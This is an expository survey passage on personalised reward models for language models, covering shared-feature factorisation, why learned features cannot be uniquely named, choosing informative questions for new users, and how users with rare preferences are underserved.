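A reward model trained on everyone's answers learns a kind of average. If half the taxi company's riders would give up smoothness for speed and the other half would do the opposite, their pooled answers split evenly, and the fitted model rates the fast and smooth routes as equally good, though hardly any rider would agree. Training a separate model for each rider avoids this, but it takes far more answers than one rider will give, especially when the features are the 4,096 numbers inside a language model.

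Reward factorisation is a compromise. Everyone shares a short list of features, and each person u has their own weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y).

The learner infers the features from many people's answers, so a new person has to answer only enough questions to estimate a short weight vector.

### Learning the shared features

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt an idea from recommender systems. Imagine a table of rewards with a row for each person and a column for each item. If tastes overlap, a few typical rows, mixed in different proportions, can reproduce all the others. No table could list every possible text, so they replace the typical rows with functions that can score any response:

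1. A pretrained reward model, which stays fixed, turns each prompt and response into a vector e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers.
2. A matrix A with B rows turns that vector into B features, φ(x, y) = A e(x, y). The rows of A are the shared basis.
3. Person i has B weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The reward is w_i·φ(x, y).
4. The learner fits A and everyone's weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_i·Δ)). Here Δ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and nᵢ is the number of answers from person i. Dividing by nᵢ gives each person the same influence.
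5. For a newcomer, the learner keeps A fixed and fits only the weights to that person's answers.

With eight features, each new person adds seven free parameters instead of 4,096. The shared matrix A still has 32,768 entries, so it can overfit even though each person adds few parameters.

The last step is ordinary logistic regression, but fitting A and the weights together is harder, because they are multiplied together and the loss can have many local minima. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 2025) therefore start from a singular value decomposition of the table of answers, a standard way to find the typical rows, and then refine the result. The decomposition requires many people to have judged the same pairs. Few datasets have this overlap, so they used language models to simulate the missing people.

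Bose and colleagues reported a large gain on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries judged language models' responses, but their released code contained a formatting error that could reveal which response people had chosen. With about four examples per newcomer, their method predicted 71.0 per cent of newcomers' choices, compared with 61.0 per cent for a single reward model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. When they formatted both responses alike, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model. Bose and colleagues told them that the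 error had affected the published figures.

### How much do personal weights add?

Four later methods differ in where they get the features and how they estimate the weights.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses named features. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire with all its possible responses and proposes 20 features, such as how playful an explanation is. A small language model then scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5. Every user answers the same questionnaire by picking the best of three or four responses, and a convex fit to those choices gives that user's weights. GPT-4o supplied all the answers, playing ten fantasy characters and eight types of reader.

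*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns two features and a shared set of starting weights. During training, the method takes one gradient step from those weights using a tenth of a person's answers, then measures the loss on the rest. It adjusts the starting weights and the features to reduce that loss. A new person's weights start at the same point and move about one step, so the weights of someone who has given few answers stay close to the typical person's.

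Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep track of how uncertain the weights are. A network turns each answer into a Gaussian over possible tastes and combines these Gaussians, giving more influence to the precise ones. The weights depend on how close the result lies to each of several shared prototypes. The predicted choice probability is

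P = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where μ is the average of the feature differences under the person's weights and s² is their variance. With μ = 1, the probability is 0.73 if the features all agree and 0.65 if s² = 4, so the model is less confident when a person's weights are spread over features that disagree.

Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a common part and a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + d_u, and allow either sign. Setting every d_u to zero leaves a single reward model, so they can measure what the personal part adds.

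| Method | Data | Answers per person | Result compared with a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thonet and colleagues | 18 simulated users | 50 or 64 | not tested; 3 to 6 points better than a separate network for each user |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM, 1,287 people | about three conversations | 64.9% against 64.2% for newcomers |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries, 40 people | 50 | 69.0% against 67.8% for newcomers |
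| Lee and colleagues | PRISM and Reddit summaries | varied from 1 to 9 in a test on PRISM | one to two points better for newcomers |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment, 200 people | 5 to 50 | 1.2 points worse for newcomers with 5 answers, no gain with more |

Personal weights improve predictions of real people's choices by a couple of percentage points at most. When Cai and colleagues retested Bose and colleagues' method on PRISM, it predicted 63.1 per cent of newcomers' choices, against 64.2 per cent for a single model. In Lee and colleagues' retest, the figures were 59.7 and 60.2 per cent. On the Reddit summaries, the method did slightly better than a single model in both retests. Gains are larger with simulated users. For the most diverse simulated population, Lee and colleagues predicted 95.1 per cent of newcomers' choices, against 90.5 per cent for a single model.

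The null result deserves the most weight, because Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 comparisons per person in Community Alignment and still found that removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. To check that their method could detect personal preferences, they planted opposing preferences for two groups in PRISM's response vectors, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the vectors encode differently. The vectors came from a reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer, and that model may have discarded much of what they disagree about.

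### The same rewards from different features

Different features can give the same rewards, as in the earlier example with a + b. When several people share the features, the choice of features also changes how their tastes seem to differ. Suppose a learner finds two features of a response, brevity b and warmth h. Ann's weights on (b, h) are (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8). A response with (b, h) = (0.9, 0.3) has a reward of 0.78 for Ann and 0.42 for Ben.

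Another learner, trained on the same answers, might find the features b + h and b − h. The response then scores (1.2, 0.6). With weights of (0.5, 0.3) for Ann and (0.5, −0.3) for Ben, it is worth 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78 to Ann and 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 to Ben, as before.

| Features | Ann's weights | Ben's weights | How the weights might be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and h | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | Ann wants brevity, Ben wants warmth |
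| b + h and b − h | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, −0.3) | they agree on one thing and want opposite things on the other |
| b and 10h | (0.8, 0.02) | (0.2, 0.08) | both care mainly about brevity |

All three rows give every response the same reward for each person. In general, if R is any invertible matrix, the learner can replace φ with Rφ and w with (R⁻¹)ᵀw, because

((R⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Rφ) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w·φ.

More answers from Ann, Ben or anyone else cannot show which row is right. The learned features also have no names, so nothing marks the first row as the natural one.

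Requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1, as Bose and colleagues do, excludes the second and third rows but still allows more than one feature map. The features 0.8b + 0.2h and 0.2b + 0.8h meet the requirement with weights of (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Ben, which makes each of them appear to care about only one feature. The requirement also prevents the model from representing people who dislike a feature that others like. In a simulated population whose members often wanted opposite things, Eldagla and colleagues found that one shared feature predicted 51 per cent of choices with non-negative weights and 89 per cent when weights could take either sign. Adding a second feature, which can point the opposite way to the first, removed this difference.

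A developer therefore can't tell what a person values from a weight of 0.8 on the third learned feature, and the learner can't sensibly ask the person how much that feature matters to them. To find out whether Ann values brevity more than Ben does, a developer can instead compare their learned rewards for two responses that differ only in length.

Features can be named once something fixes what they are. Thonet and colleagues define each feature in words before anyone answers. Shenfeld and colleagues name theirs afterwards, by taking the axes along which the learned scores vary most and having GPT-4 read the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each. GPT-4 produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had used to build their simulated users.

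Labels added to the axes afterwards are less reliable than the axes themselves. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of texts illustrating the same six concepts, then computed a direction for each concept from each model's texts. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine of 0.67, where 1 means identical. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the same learned feature could be labelled as favouring repetition or opposing it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

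### Choosing a newcomer's questions

Once the shared features are fixed, only a few weights are unknown, and the theory of choosing comparisons for a linear reward applies. The theory is more likely to help here than in the training runs where Oh and colleagues found random pairs hard to beat, because here the features do not change as answers come in.

Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. This is the pair with the largest ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' features and H is the Fisher information from the earlier answers plus a small constant. Among differences of a given length, the one that maximizes this quantity, ν, points in the direction that earlier questions covered least. They then steer a language model to write one response with features ½ν and another with features −½ν, both in ordinary prose.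 With simulated users, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The choice of basis also matters. If the learner multiplies the warmth feature by ten, a difference of length 1 in the new feature is only a tenth of a unit of the original warmth, so searching for the least-covered direction of a given length may produce a different question. Picking from a fixed pool of pairs largely avoids this, because rescaling or mixing the features leaves ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ unchanged for every pair, apart from the effect of the small constant.

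Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77 per cent. This is encouraging, but the study did not test a version improved with a single reward model shared by all users, which might also have beaten the ordinary response.

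In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) personalize image generators by planning all the questions before the user answers any. Each question shows four images and asks the user to pick the best. The user's reward is linear in features from CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in the same space. Like Scheid and colleagues, they have no answers to estimate choice probabilities from, so they assume that the user is equally likely to pick each image. The information from a question then depends only on the spread of the four feature vectors around their average. With two images, it would be ¼ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between their feature vectors.

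The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, which rules out checking every set of four prompts. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each of four prompt-writing policies uses each word at each step. They prove that this problem is concave, so a standard algorithm finds the best solution. They also give more weight to information about directions that matter for the images the user is likely to request.

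In the main test of prediction, GPT-4.1-mini simulated users who each wanted one of ten styles, such as watercolour or film noir. The learned weights predicted about 60 per cent of new choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Asking random questions gave worse predictions when there were few questions. But even the smallest training set had ten rounds of six choices, and 60 choices is a lot to ask of a new user. CLIP's features are not learned from other users' answers. A smaller set of features learned from those answers would leave fewer weights to estimate, if it suited the new user's preferences.

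A chatbot may have even less freedom to choose what to ask people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) considers people who ask a few questions of their own in a single session and don't return. The system can choose which two answers to show them, but not what the questions are about. It has to infer whatever it can't learn in the session from what earlier users had in common.

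### People outside the shared features

Suppose the taxi company has 1,000 riders. Most of them differ mainly in how they trade speed against smoothness, with weights that typically lie 0.2 from the average. Ten use wheelchairs and put a weight of 0.9 on a step-free drop-off, which everyone else ignores. If the features vary equally, the squared deviations add up to about 990 × 0.04 = 40 for the speed-smoothness trade-off and 10 × 0.81 = 8 for the drop-off. A basis with room for only one of them will keep the trade-off. Yet leaving out the trade-off would add 0.04 to a typical rider's squared error, while leaving out the drop-off adds 0.81 to each wheelchair user's.

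The company can't fix this by asking those ten riders more questions. Two routes that differ only in the drop-off have Δ = 0 in the shared features, so a rule that selects informative questions will never choose that pair. The company could look for an unusually low β, as Bobu and colleagues' robot did, but a dozen answers are too few to estimate it well.

A feature map with more features can represent rarer concerns but requires more answers from everyone. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features. Cai and colleagues found little benefit beyond two.

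Small groups can still gain from sharing a feature map if their concerns overlap with the majority's. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) simulated groups with different preferences and compared two methods, one that gave each group its own weights on shared features and one that gave each group a separate reward model. In both cases, they trained the language model for whichever group was worst off. In one task, the majority wanted concise film reviews and the minority wanted concise, positive ones. When the minority supplied 1 per cent of the data, its average score was 0.69 with shared features and 0.59 with separate models. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81.

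In a second task, both groups wanted correct answers to maths problems, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. Sharing features helped the minority when it supplied up to 10 per cent of the data. At 15 and 20 per cent, separate models served it better (0.32 against 0.28, and 0.30 against 0.27). A group with enough answers of its own may be better off without features shaped mostly by people who want the opposite. Mukherjee and colleagues also give a bound in which every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This can't hold for a group that has answered nothing, since its weights can't be learned from other groups' answers.

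Cai and colleagues tried to help poorly served individuals by giving more influence to people whose choices the model predicts badly. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of newcomers from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent. These figures are low partly because of chance. The median person in Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM data had 15 test answers. If everyone had that many and the model were right 65 per cent of the time for each person, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43 per cent. Distinguishing people who are badly served from those who scored low by chance would take more answers from each person.

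Some people are badly served because the options don't suit them, even though the features do. In Thonet and colleagues' role-playing data, GPT-4o wrote the actions that Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian, could choose from, and most were too polite for him. A language model acting as judge rated how well the actions chosen for each character fitted them, giving Grog's an average of 2.87 out of 5, compared with 3.46 across all characters. After training on the reward learned from those choices, the system wrote new actions for him that scored 3.30. His choices among unsuitable actions still revealed the direction of his preferences because the 20 features included what he cared about.
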